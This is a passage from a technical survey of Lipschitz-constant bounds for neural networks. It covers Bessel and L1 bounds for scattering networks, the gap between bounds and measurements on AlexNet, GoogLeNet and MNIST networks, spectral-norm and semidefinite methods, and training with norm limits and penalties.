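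The Haar filters divide the energy in the same way. Here ω is now measured in cycles per unit length, and sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx). A box of width w and area 1 has the squared frequency response sinc²(wω), and the Haar wavelet of the same width has sinc²(wω/2) · sin²(πwω/2). Because sinc(wω) = sinc(wω/2) · cos(πwω/2), the two add up to sinc²(wω/2), the squared response of a box half as wide.

Adding the squared frequency responses of the wavelets of widths 4, 2 and 1 to that of a box of width 4 gives sinc²(ω/2), which never exceeds 1. The network's averaging filter has width 8, and its response is nowhere larger in magnitude than that of the box of width 4. The four filters at each node therefore have a joint Bessel bound of 1. The sum of their squared spectral norms is about 2.6, and the sum of their squared L1 norms is 4.

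To extend this to a whole network, let Bₘ be the largest Bessel bound at any node in layer m, with the node's output filter included. The last layer contains only output filters. Balan and colleagues prove that the network has the Lipschitz bound

√( B₁ · max(1, B₂) · max(1, B₃) · … ).

The proof follows the energy of a difference through the layers. As before, layer m passes on yₘ and sends zₘ to outputs, and y₀ = 1. The activations never enlarge a difference, so yₘ + zₘ ≤ Bₘ · yₘ₋₁. When we add these inequalities over all layers, we get

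z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + … ≤ B₁ + (B₂ − 1) · y₁ + (B₃ − 1) · y₂ + ….

We replace each Bₘ after the first by max(1, Bₘ), so that no bracket is negative. The energy yₘ is at most the product of the first m factors. Substituting this product for yₘ reduces the right-hand side to the product of all the factors, and its square root is the Lipschitz bound. The maximum with 1 is necessary because a later layer that weakens its input can't reduce energy that has already left through an earlier output.

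All four factors are 1 in the Haar network, which completes the proof that its constant is 1. Wiatowski and Bölcskei had assumed that no layer's Bessel bound exceeds 1, and Balan and colleagues removed this assumption.

Bessel bounds work only for p = 2, because Plancherel's identity has no counterpart for other norms. *On the Wavelet Scattering Transform and Its Generalizations* (Chua, 2023) studies scattering transforms in other Lq norms and proves in specific cases that they are stable under smooth deformations. A small L2 constant also gives only a weak bound on individual output values when every pixel changes. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph changes by ε, the L2 norm of the change is 388ε, so an L2 constant of 1 allows a single output value to change by up to 388ε. An L1 bound of 1 for p = ∞ limits the change in every output value to at most ε.

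### A network with merging and multiplication

The second example has five outputs. The input goes to one filter that gives the first output and to four other filters. The first of these four produces a signal u, and a pointwise norm with an exponent of at least 2 merges the results of the other three into a signal v. The signals u and v each have their own output. In the second layer, three filters act on u and two on v. One result from u leads to the fourth output. A pointwise norm merges the other two results from u with one result from v, and the network multiplies this merged signal by the other result from v. One more filter, applied to the product, gives the fifth output.

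Balan and colleagues specified the filters by their Fourier transforms. Each filter passes one band of frequencies at full strength, tapers smoothly at the band's edges, and blocks everything else. The bands of filters that share an input do not overlap. All twelve filters have a spectral norm of 1, but their L1 norms range from 1.83 to 2.64. As with the ideal low-pass filter, a fairly sharp cutoff in frequency requires weights that oscillate and decay slowly.

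From the norms that Balan and colleagues print, with addition wherever branches merge or multiply, the L1 calculation gives these bounds for the five outputs:

| Output | L1 bound |
|---|---|
| Directly from the input | 1.8 |
| From u | 4.3 |
| From v | 12.8 |
| From u through a second-layer filter | 11.4 |
| From the product | 97.4 |
| All five together (p = 2) | 99.0 |

Balan and colleagues report 98.3, but they give the sum of the squared bounds as 966.26, whose square root is 31.1. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since the square root of 9,662.6 is 98.3. The small difference between 98.3 and 99.0 does not affect the comparison.

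The Bessel bound is √2, or about 1.41. Filters that share an input have disjoint bands, so their joint Bessel bound is 1, and merging with an exponent of at least 2 adds no energy. Only the multiplication increases the squared bound, by a factor of 2.

In their simulation, Balan and colleagues generated a million pairs of random signals. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 1.1937, which is only a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant because random signals may miss the worst case.

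We can separate the causes of the gap by improving the L1 calculation one step at a time. Using spectral norms removes the loss within each filter. Merging branches with the root of the sum of squares, which is valid here for p = 2, removes some of the loss where they meet.

| Calculation | Bound for p = 2 |
|---|---|
| L1 norms, adding branches | 99.0 |
| L1 norms, root of the sum of squares at merges | 50.6 |
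| Spectral norms, adding branches | 8.7 |
| Spectral norms, root of the sum of squares at merges | 4.7 |
| Bessel bounds | 1.4 |

Most of the excess in this network comes from the filters. A path through three filters can have an L1 factor of 2.08 · 2.32 · 2.64, or about 12.7, although the filters' spectral norms multiply to 1. In the Haar network, branching was the larger cause of the excess.

### The condition on multiplication

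All the bounds in the last table assume that both signals stay between −1 and 1 before the network multiplies them. None of the twelve filters meets the L1 condition that would guarantee this, so the proof establishes neither 98.3 nor √2 for inputs with values up to 1.

The L1 norms can also be used to repair the bounds, since they limit the amplitude at each step. If the merges take the root of the sum of squares, the two signals that the network multiplies are at most 10.1 and 8.3 times the largest input value. Larger merge exponents give smaller amplitudes. Both signals stay within 1 if no input value exceeds 0.099, so the L1 bound of 99.0 and the Bessel bound of √2 are valid for such inputs.

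For inputs with values up to 1, we have to include the amplitudes in the rule for products. The L1 bound then rises to about 876, and the Bessel bound to √2 · 10.1, or about 14.3. The Bessel method also needs the L1 norms here, because a limit on a signal's energy doesn't limit its peak.

The simulation doesn't show which bound applies, because Balan and colleagues do not give the amplitude of their random signals. In a network that multiplies signals, the ratio of output distance to input distance depends on that amplitude.

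If we add the bounded activations that Zou and colleagues require before a multiplication, both 99.0 and √2 hold for every input.

### The linear program

The product of Bessel bounds can itself be too large, because it allows the same energy to both leave through an output and continue to the next layer. Zou and colleagues' linear program rules this out.

They tested it on a network with the same layout as the second example but different filters, some of which overlap in frequency. The multiplication counts as a layer of its own, so there are four layers. Zou and colleagues list these Bessel bounds:

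| Layer | All filters, B⁽¹⁾ | To the next layer, B⁽²⁾ | To outputs, B⁽³⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.433 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.433 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (multiplication) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a difference with energy 1 enters the network. The first layer can pass on all of it and also send 0.433 to its output, since the two together must not exceed 1.433. The second layer can do the same. The multiplication then doubles the energy from 1 to 2, and the last layer sends all of it to the output. The total output energy is 0.433 + 0.433 + 2 = 2.866, the largest value the linear program allows.

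Zou and colleagues compare the linear program's bound with two simpler formulas. The product of the B⁽¹⁾, with any factor below 1 replaced by 1, gives 4.102 in their paper, although the exact expression they print equals 4.107. The other formula uses only B⁽²⁾ and B⁽³⁾. It allows each of the first three layers to output an energy of 1 without reducing the energy it passes on, for a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. All these numbers are limits on energy, so the Lipschitz bounds are their square roots: 1.69 for the linear program, 2.03 for the product and 2.24 for the sum.

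The listed Bessel bounds do not match the printed filters. In the first layer, two filters overlap, and both have a response of e^(−1/3) at the middle of the overlap. These responses add up to 1.433, but B⁽¹⁾ is defined by the sum of their squares, which is 1.027. In the second layer, an output filter and another filter both have a response of 1 at frequency 1.5, so B⁽¹⁾ is 2. With these corrections, the linear program gives 3.03 instead of 2.866. This is still the smallest of the three bounds, since the product remains 4.107 and the sum remains 5.

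Balan gives smaller values for the same filters, 2.299 for the linear program and 2.943 for the product. These values follow from B⁽¹⁾ = 1.433 in each of the first three layers and B⁽²⁾ = 1 in every layer, which leaves out the factor of 2 for the multiplication.

Zou and colleagues describe the linear program as tight when only the filters' Bessel bounds are known, though particular filters can have a much smaller Lipschitz constant. They add that the global constant may be irrelevant in some applications, because the inputs come from a limited distribution and only stability near those inputs matters.

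### From designed filters to learned ones

The Haar network shows that the L1 bound for p = 2 can exceed the exact constant by any factor if the network is deep enough. It doesn't establish how large the excess is in a trained network. In both 2017 examples, the filters that share an input divide the frequencies among themselves, which is the most favourable case for Bessel bounds.

Learned filters could fall anywhere between the Haar wavelets and a set for which the Bessel method has no advantage over the L1 calculation. For example, if three copies of the blur (¼, ½, ¼) share an input, their joint Bessel bound is 3, the same as the sum of their squared L1 norms.

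Learned filters also have no formula for deriving their Bessel bounds by hand. Zou and colleagues note this for the image classifiers AlexNet and GoogLeNet, whose bounds they had to compute numerically from the weights, using discrete Fourier transforms.

For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the linear program gives the same bound as the product of the layers' Bessel bounds, because both networks produce features only at the end and no energy leaves early. It gives a smaller bound only if hidden layers have outputs of their own, as in a scattering network. For a plain chain of layers, the square root of the product of Bessel bounds is the product of the layers' exact spectral norms. The L1 method replaces each exact norm with the spectral norm of a norm matrix, which is at most 24 times as large for a layer with 3×3 kernels and 64 channels on each side. The actual ratio depends on the signs and frequencies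 of the learned weights.

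## Trained networks: how far the bounds lie from what is measured

The earliest layer constants for a trained convolutional network are those Szegedy and colleagues list for AlexNet. They give the spectral norm of each of its eight layers with weights: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product is about 793,000. In *When Harmonic Analysis Meets Machine Learning*, Balan (2017) cites the same paper for values of 20 for the first layer and 7.3 for the fourth, which make the product 5,612,006.

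Zou and colleagues repeated the calculation for another trained copy of AlexNet, up to the last convolution. Their five constants are 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1, with a product of 2,510. The small first constant partly reflects the units, because they measured pixels from 0 to 255. With pixels from 0 to 1, the same network would have a first constant of 67 and a product of about 640,000. The scale doesn't affect comparisons between numbers for the same network, such as these:

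| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2,510 | 9.67 × 10¹² |
| Largest local constant, 500 images | 1.44 | – |
| Largest ratio, a million image pairs | 0.00732 | 0.0484 |
| Largest ratio without ReLU | 0.0908 | 1,100 |

GoogLeNet's product is so large because it has 21 factors. Zou and colleagues count each of its nine branching blocks as two layers. The factors range from 2.2 to 7.6, and a typical one is about 4.

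Neither AlexNet product is a valid bound. Szegedy and colleagues assume that max pooling never enlarges an L2 difference, and Zou and colleagues multiply only the constants of the convolutions. But AlexNet's pooling windows overlap, so each max-pooling layer needs a factor of 2. The two max-pooling layers before the last convolution raise 2,510 to about 10,000, and all three raise 793,000 to 6.3 million, not counting any factor for the normalisation layers in the original network.

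### Why the measurements are only lower bounds

Zou and colleagues drew pairs of photographs at random and divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. As in the earlier simulation with random signals, the largest ratio is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Random pairs of photographs are unlikely to come close to the worst case. The difference between two outputs is the sum of many small changes along the straight line from one photograph to the other. The network may not be very sensitive in the direction of that line, and the changes at different points along it can cancel each other.

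A local constant uses the most sensitive direction instead. Close to a given image, each ReLU stays on or off and each max-pooling window keeps the same pixel, so the network is linear there. Zou and colleagues deleted the rows and columns of the layer matrices that belong to inactive values, multiplied the remaining matrices, and computed the largest singular value of the product. The maximum over 500 images was 1.44, almost 200 times the largest ratio between pairs.

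They also prove that the Lipschitz constant over all permitted images equals the largest local constant. The figure of 1.44 comes from only 500 images, so it is another lower bound. Zou and colleagues think it is nearly tight because 50 pictures of one kind of fish gave a similar range of values and 50 images of random noise gave smaller ones. Neither test searched for images with an unusually large local constant, so the true constant could be anywhere from 1.44 to about 10,000. The upper bound is therefore at most 7,000 times too large.

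When Zou and colleagues moved away from an image in its most sensitive direction, the ratio fell as the step grew, and only tiny steps came close to the local constant. In a test on 50 images, a step in this direction with an L2 norm of the order of 1,000, or about 2.5 grey levels per pixel value on average, changed AlexNet's label. Most random directions were less effective at changing the label.

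### What L1 norms would change

All these products use spectral norms. Replacing them with the spectral norms of the norm matrices could only increase the bound for p = 2. Under the √(nc) limit from the section on real layers, the bound could grow by a factor of at most 48 to 59 for each of AlexNet's second to fifth convolutions, or at most 6.6 million for the four together.

The actual factor depends on the signs of the weights. For independent Gaussian weights, a rough calculation gives a factor of 21 to 24 per layer and about 250,000 for all four layers together. Trained filters have more structure than random ones, so these figures only indicate how large the effect could be.

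For p = 1 and p = ∞, the L1 norms of the filters give the exact Lipschitz constant of each layer. To see how loose the product of these constants is as a bound for the whole network, we would have to compare it with local Lipschitz constants in the same norm, but Zou and colleagues measured only L2 distances.

### Tests of K1 to K4

Pintore and Després compared the product bound with four others. K1 allows for some cancellation, K3 is their path-sum bound, and K4 combines these two ideas. K2, by Scaman and Virmaux, uses the singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by a set of input directions, the factor by which it stretches each one, and the resulting output directions. K2 accounts for how well the strongly stretched outputs of one layer match the inputs that the next layer stretches most. Computing K2 exactly requires trying every on/off pattern of the neurons between two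 layers, which is possible only for small layers.

Their first test used 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. With only 16 hidden neurons, they could try all 65,536 on/off patterns and find the largest L-infinity norm, which they call K. K can be larger than the true constant, because some patterns may not occur for any input. On average, K was 14 per cent of the product bound. K4 was 29 per cent, about twice K, while K2 was 33 per cent, K1 45 per cent and K3 55 per cent.

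They also built networks that approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 by adding up finer and finer zigzag functions. The exact constant of these networks is known. With six activation steps, the bounds were:

| Exact constant | K4 | K3 | K2 | K1 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 1.98 | 7 | 49 | 66 | 2,049 |

K4 was exact at every depth listed when the zigzag function was written with one formula. With another formula for the same function, K4 grew linearly with depth and all the other bounds grew exponentially. For networks that approximate the product xy, every bound grew exponentially.

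Pintore and Després then trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network has two convolutions, each followed by pooling, and then two fully connected layers. Network A has average pooling after the first convolution and max pooling after the second. Network B has max pooling in both places, and network C is like B but with twice as many filters and hidden neurons. All three classified 97 to 98 per cent of the test digits correctly. For p = ∞, the bounds were:

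| Network | Product bound | K3 | K1 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76,020 | 33,640 | 12,680 | 8,197 |
| B | 392,500 | 128,600 | 64,210 | 33,280 |
| C | 638,800 | 160,200 | 100,700 | 38,320 |

K4 is 9 to 17 times smaller than the product bound. For p = 1 all the values are lower. For network B, for example, the product bound is 8,916 and K4 is 995. When Pintore and Després added a strong penalty on squared weights during training, K4 for network C fell from 38,320 to 2,307 for p = ∞, and test accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent. They did not measure the sensitivity of these networks, so the results show how much K4 improves on the product bound but not how far it is from the true constant.

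### Two treatments of max pooling

These figures come from what Pintore and Després call the implicit treatment of max pooling. It writes the maximum of a window as half the sum of its values plus half of a second sum, in which the largest value has a plus sign and the others have a minus sign. Their explicit treatment takes the maximum of two values at a time, first along rows and then along columns, using the formula based on |a − b|.

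The explicit treatment gave far larger numbers, such as a product bound of 981 million for network B. By the paper's definitions, both treatments should give the same product bound for p = ∞. The published values differ by a factor of 2,500 for network B and 40,000 for network C. These factors are the squares of the products of the filter counts, 5 · 10 and 10 · 20. An error in the computation therefore probably made the explicit values too large, and the paper's conclusion that the implicit treatment is sharper needs a new test.

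Both treatments also overestimate the Lipschitz constant of max pooling for p = ∞. With 2×2 windows, for which the paper develops its theory, each assigns max pooling a factor of 4, although its true constant is 1. Networks B and C each have two max-pooling layers, so the unnecessary factor is 16. Removing it lowers the product bound for network B from 392,500 to about 24,500, which is less than K4. Pintore and Després trained B and C with three penalty strengths each, and the corrected product bound is below the published K4 in five of the six cases. If we also leave max pooling in place in the path-sum calculation, the bound for network B should fall to about 8,000, apart from effects at the image edges.

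The same factor affects the comparison between networks A and B. For p = ∞, the product bound rises about fivefold from A to B, mostly because the calculation assigns 4 to max pooling and 1 to average pooling. For p = 1, the bound rises about fourfold, but this reflects a real difference between the pooling layers, as the true constants are 1 for max pooling and ¼ for average pooling.

### Worst directions that do not line up

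The product bound is exact only if the input that one layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is 4. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that when square matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their spectral norms is 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

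Trained weights have no such simple formula, but random weights show how much misalignment can matter. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies fully connected networks with a common random initialisation and no biases. If the layers are wide enough, the Lipschitz constant grows only in proportion to the square root of 1 + ln L, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten increases it by a factor of about 1.8, apart from fixed constants.

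The product bound grows much faster. The initialisation is chosen so that a layer and its ReLU preserve the squared length of a signal on average, but a wide hidden layer multiplies the length by about 2.8 in the most sensitive direction, so nine more layers raise the L2 product bound by a factor of about 11,600.

For p = ∞, each layer multiplies the bound by about 1.13 times the square root of the width, or 36 for 1,000 neurons. Adding nine layers therefore multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁴. The path-sum bound is hardly better, because the absolute values of the weights add up to nearly the same total in every row of a wide random matrix. A convolutional layer with 3×3 kernels and 64 input channels has 576 weights per output, so its L-infinity norm would be about 27 with the same initialisation.

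Training changes the weights, so these results don't carry over directly to trained networks. But they show that a network can have a large L1 bound before training, so a large bound alone doesn't mean that training has made the network fragile.

### Inactive neurons

ReLU also reduces the true constant without affecting the product bound. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, so the true constant is 0 while the product bound is a million.

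More often, the biases determine which neurons are active together, as in the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b). Kuang and colleagues extend this example to an even number d of neurons with alternating signs. The true Lipschitz constant is 0 if all the biases are equal and d/2 if they alternate between 1 and −1, but the product of the layers' spectral norms is d in both cases.

Zou and colleagues tested the effect of ReLU by replacing it with the identity in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The largest ratio between image pairs rose 12-fold for AlexNet and about 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet, while the product bound stayed the same. So ReLU reduced the output change for these pairs, especially in the deeper network. Even without ReLU, the product bound for GoogLeNet was almost ten billion times the largest measured ratio. This could be because the directions that each layer amplifies most don't line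 up with those of the next layer, or because random pairs may miss the inputs that give the largest ratios.

### Rescaling the weights

Rescaling the weights can inflate the product bound without changing the function, as the two versions of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) showed. Kuang and colleagues measured how much of a trained network's bound comes from unfavourable scaling.

Kuang and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The product of its spectral norms was 26.78. A numerical search for the best scale of each hidden neuron reduced this to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method described below, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54 per cent of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. They add that the difference almost disappears in other cases, for example when the training method adapts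 its step size to each weight.

For p = ∞, we can find the best rescaling without a search. Starting with the first layer, we divide the weights and bias of each output channel by the corresponding row sum of the norm matrix, and multiply the next layer's weights from that channel by the same number. We repeat this for each subsequent layer except the last. ReLU and max pooling commute with multiplication by a positive number, so the network still computes the same function. Every layer except the last now has an L-infinity norm of 1, and the last has norm K3, so the path-sum bound equals the product bound after the best rescaling. In the MNIST networks above, this rescaling reduces the product bound by a factor of 2.3 to 4.

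### Better spectral norms for single layers

For p = 2, computing each layer's spectral norm accurately can reduce the product bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) compares several ways to do this.

The Fourier method is exact if the image wraps around at its edges. It needs one singular value decomposition per frequency, so a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56×56 image requires 3,136 decompositions of 64×64 matrices. With zero padding, the layer's matrix has a Toeplitz structure, in which the entries along each diagonal are equal within a block, and the Fourier transform no longer splits it into separate frequencies. Some methods derive upper bounds from the spectrum of such matrices with little computation, but Delattre and colleagues note that these bounds do not converge to the exact norm.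 Power iteration converges to the exact norm from below, so the estimates it gives along the way are not upper bounds.

Delattre and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which converges to the spectral norm from above and so gives an upper bound after every step. Each step replaces the matrix W by W*W, where W* is the conjugate transpose. This squares all singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates. We then take a norm of the result and undo the squaring with a root. With the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the worst case is a matrix whose singular values are all equal. For a 64×64 matrix of this kind, the bound is 8 times the spectral norm at the start and 7 per cent too large after five steps.

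The theorem holds for any matrix norm that satisfies ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖, including the L-infinity operator norm, so we can also use L1 norms of kernels. For a single kernel, W*W is the convolution with the kernel's autocorrelation, whose entries are the dot products of the kernel with shifted copies of itself. For (1, 1, −1) the autocorrelation is (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1). Its L1 norm is 5, so one step gives a bound of √5, which is the exact spectral norm, while the L1 norm of the original kernel gives a bound of 3.

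The two-channel layer from the section on real layers has an exact spectral norm of 3.66, and its norm matrix gave a bound of 4.13. After one Gram step the norm matrix is [[9, 7], [7, 5]], and the square root of its spectral norm gives a bound of 3.78. The step removes three-quarters of the excess because terms with opposite signs can cancel before we take absolute values. Each further step nearly doubles the width of the kernels, so the amount of computation rises quickly.

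### Semidefinite methods

Even exact spectral norms leave the errors that arise between layers. Semidefinite programs reduce these by using more information about the activation function. Suppose that the input to a ReLU changes by u and its output by v. Since v always lies between 0 and u, we have

v² ≤ uv.

LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind, multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results. It searches for the multipliers that give the smallest L2 Lipschitz bound for the whole network. ECLipsE is faster because it works through the layers one at a time.

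Kuang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a difference of two neurons, ReLU(3x + a) − ReLU(2x + b). Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two branches gives a bound of 5. Using the fact that each ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to 3. This is exact for the worst choice of a and b, but if both are 0, the true constant is 1. Semidefinite methods ignore the biases, so they can't give this smaller value, but they automatically find the best scale for each neuron.

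Large convolutional layers are difficult for these methods. A program that treats AlexNet's first layer as an ordinary matrix needs a multiplier for each of its 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 output values. If a convolution has a stride of 1 and wrap-around edges, shifting the image doesn't change the problem, so we can average a set of multipliers over all shifts without making the bound worse. One multiplier per channel is then enough, and the Fourier transform splits the large matrix condition into a small one for each frequency. Fully connected layers at the end of a network break this symmetry.

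The methods also serve different norms:

| Method | Norm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm matrix | every p, exact for 1 and ∞ | upper bound for a layer |
| Fourier transform | p = 2 | exact for a layer with wrap-around edges |
| Power iteration | p = 2 | estimate from below for a layer |
| Toeplitz spectrum | p = 2 | upper bound for a layer |
| Gram iteration | p = 2 | converging upper bound for a layer |
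| Semidefinite program | mostly p = 2 | upper bound for a network |

Dirksen and colleagues mention a version of LipSDP for the L-infinity norm. Among the alternatives for that norm, K3 and K4 are closest to the L1 product bound in the amount of computation they need. K3 takes one pass through the network, and K4 requires the norms of combined layers.

### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

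For a ReLU network, we could in principle go through every on/off pattern that some input produces and take the largest norm. The MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues has 200 hidden neurons, so there are up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, patterns. Integer programming and branch-and-bound algorithms rule out many of them at once, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that combines an exponential-time search with semidefinite programming to reduce some of the remaining error. A local constant for a small enough neighbourhood is much easier to compute, because the network is linear there and has only one pattern to check.

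The NP-hardness results by Scaman and Virmaux and by Froese and colleagues imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the global Lipschitz constant for all networks, unless P = NP.

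## Training experiments: holding the norms down

The layer norms in the product bound are easy to control during training. Researchers have tried this because a network that reacts less sharply to its input may do better on new data and may be harder to fool. So far, the experiments support the first idea better than the second.

### Rescaling after each step

Gouk and colleagues choose a limit λ for the operator norm of every layer. After each training step, they replace the weight matrix W of each layer by

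W / max(1, ‖W‖ₚ/λ).

A layer within the limit stays as it is, and a layer with a norm of 2λ has all its weights halved. No permitted matrix is closer to W in the operator norm than the rescaled one. By the triangle inequality, every matrix with a norm of at most λ is at least ‖W‖ₚ − λ away from W, and the rescaled matrix is exactly that far away. Batch normalisation is rescaled in the same way, with its largest multiplier as the norm. If d layers are within the limit and nothing else enlarges differences, the product bound is at most λᵈ.

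For p = 1 and p = ∞, the limit holds exactly. For p = 2, Gouk and colleagues run only one step of the power method per update. When they later ran it to convergence on a network with λ = 4, the norms of some layers exceeded 4. They therefore recommend p = 1 or p = ∞ to anyone who needs a guarantee.

Gouk and colleagues first tried the method on a curve with one input, sin(x) + ⅕ cos(19x), a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. For intermediate values of λ, the networks learned the slow wave but not the ripple, as intended. With λ = 1, they failed to learn even the slow wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The researchers suspect that the optimiser caused this failure.

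For ReLU networks with p = 1 or p = ∞, the limit alone can explain the failure. The slope of such a network at any point is the sum of the weight products along the routes active there. It can't exceed the sum of the positive products or fall below the sum of the negative ones, so the largest and smallest slopes differ by at most the path-sum bound. With λ = 1 that bound is at most 1, but the sine's slopes range from −1 to 1, a difference of 2. With λ = 2 and three weight layers, the slopes can differ by up to 8, which is enough for the sine but not for the full curve, whose largest and smallest slopes differ by about 9.6.

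### Accuracy on new data

The 2018 version of the paper compares the three norms on several image datasets. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. VGG19 is a plain chain of layers, and the wide residual networks always use batch normalisation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data and network | No limit | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
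|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 88.39 | 88.94 | 88.98 | 88.33 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 with batch normalisation | 90.45 | 92.05 | 93.25 | 92.79 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 95.33 | 95.71 | 95.64 | 95.40 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 56.14 | 57.82 | 57.51 | 58.09 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 with batch normalisation | 64.17 | 69.32 | 70.19 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | 78.30 | 78.67 | 78.98 | 79.06 |
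| Fashion-MNIST, two convolutions | 91.49 | 91.80 | 91.64 | 91.89 |
| SVHN, VGG with batch normalisation | 96.90 | 97.97 | 98.03 | 97.91 |

Combining a limit with batch normalisation in VGG19 gives the clearest gains, up to 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy differs much less between the three norms. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 93 per cent has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and each figure seems to come from a single training run. Gouk and colleagues conclude that p = 2 was consistently best for natural images, but p = ∞ has the highest accuracy in two of the CIFAR-100 rows.

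They also trained small fully connected networks on ten tabular datasets. Combining the p = ∞ limit with batch normalisation gave the highest mean accuracy on seven of the ten. On a vowel-recognition task, the combination reached 90.9 per cent, against 86.2 for batch normalisation alone, 76.4 for the limit alone and 82.3 for neither. In the 2021 version of the paper, Gouk and colleagues describe the method as uncompetitive on its own but highly effective alongside other regularisers, especially when training data are scarce.

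The limits that gave the best accuracy were far too loose for a useful Lipschitz bound. A limit of 4 on each of 19 layers allows a product of 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion. With p = 2, VGG19 was less accurate at λ = 2 than at larger limits, and a limit of 2 still allows a product of 2¹⁹, or more than half a million. To keep the product below 10, each layer would need a limit of about 1.13.

Better accuracy may not require a worst-case bound. In *MaxGain*, Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) rescale a layer according to the largest enlargement it produces on the current batch of training images. This enlargement can be much smaller than the operator norm, so the method gives no Lipschitz bound, but they report that its accuracy compares favourably with that of other common regularisers.

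### Norm decay and adversarial attacks

Liang and Huang use a penalty instead of a hard limit. Their method, norm decay, minimises

training loss + (β/N) · (‖W₁‖ₚ + … + ‖W_N‖ₚ),

where N is the number of convolutional and fully connected layers, p is 1 or ∞, and β sets the strength. For p = ∞, a layer's norm depends only on the output channel with the largest sum of absolute weights. The penalty therefore pushes every non-zero weight of that channel towards 0 by the same amount and leaves the other channels alone. After the step, a different channel may have the largest sum. To keep the push from jumping between channels, Liang and Huang average it over successive steps.

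Liang and Huang trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with Auto Attack, a standard set of strong attacks. With changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel value, the attacks fooled the networks on practically every image, with or without norm control, so they compared the networks at 1/255. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the percentage accuracy under attack.

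| Training | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| p = 1, β = 10⁻⁵ | 90.8 / 60.1 | 93.4 / 37.5 | 93.3 / 36.7 | 91.9 / 34.3 |
| p = 1, β = 10⁻⁴ | 90.6 / 61.1 | 93.5 / 38.3 | 93.3 / 38.2 | 91.6 / 28.1 |
| p = 1, β = 10⁻³ | 91.1 / 62.5 | 93.4 / 37.7 | 93.8 / 36.0 | 92.3 / 31.1 |
| p = 1, β = 10⁻² | 88.1 / 56.5 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.7 / 29.2 |
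| p = ∞, β = 10⁻⁵ | 90.6 / 60.1 | 93.0 / 37.6 | 93.2 / 37.4 | 91.9 / 30.6 |
| p = ∞, β = 10⁻⁴ | 90.8 / 60.8 | 93.1 / 38.9 | 92.8 / 37.6 | 91.8 / 27.9 |
| p = ∞, β = 10⁻³ | 91.1 / 60.0 | 93.8 / 34.7 | 93.6 / 31.0 | 92.0 / 27.7 |
| p = ∞, β = 10⁻² | 91.8 / 56.9 | 93.0 / 20.0 | 93.0 / 28.6 | 93.4 / 23.2 |

Most settings raised accuracy on unaltered images a little, but ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights, raised it more on three of the four networks. On ResNet-18, for example, accuracy with weight decay reached 94.3 per cent.

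Mild penalties made little difference to the first three networks' accuracy under attack and slightly lowered RegNetX's. A strength of 10⁻² lowered the attacked accuracy of all four, by as much as 17 points for ResNet-18 with p = ∞. A stronger penalty didn't always lower attacked accuracy, though. At 10⁻¹ with p = 1, SENet-18 rose to 42.3 per cent under attack, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 78.0.

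Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights has to give up some local flatness around the training images to stay accurate. Batch normalisation complicates this explanation because the penalty doesn't apply to the normalisation layers. In some runs their norms exploded while those of the convolutions shrank, so the product bound may not have fallen. Liang and Huang repeated the test with a cap of 5 on the norm of each normalisation layer. Accuracy under attack stayed about the same as in networks without norm control, except when the penalty was strong, where accuracy often fell and some networks failed to learn. Even with this cap, ten normalisation layers can still multiply the bound by almost ten million.

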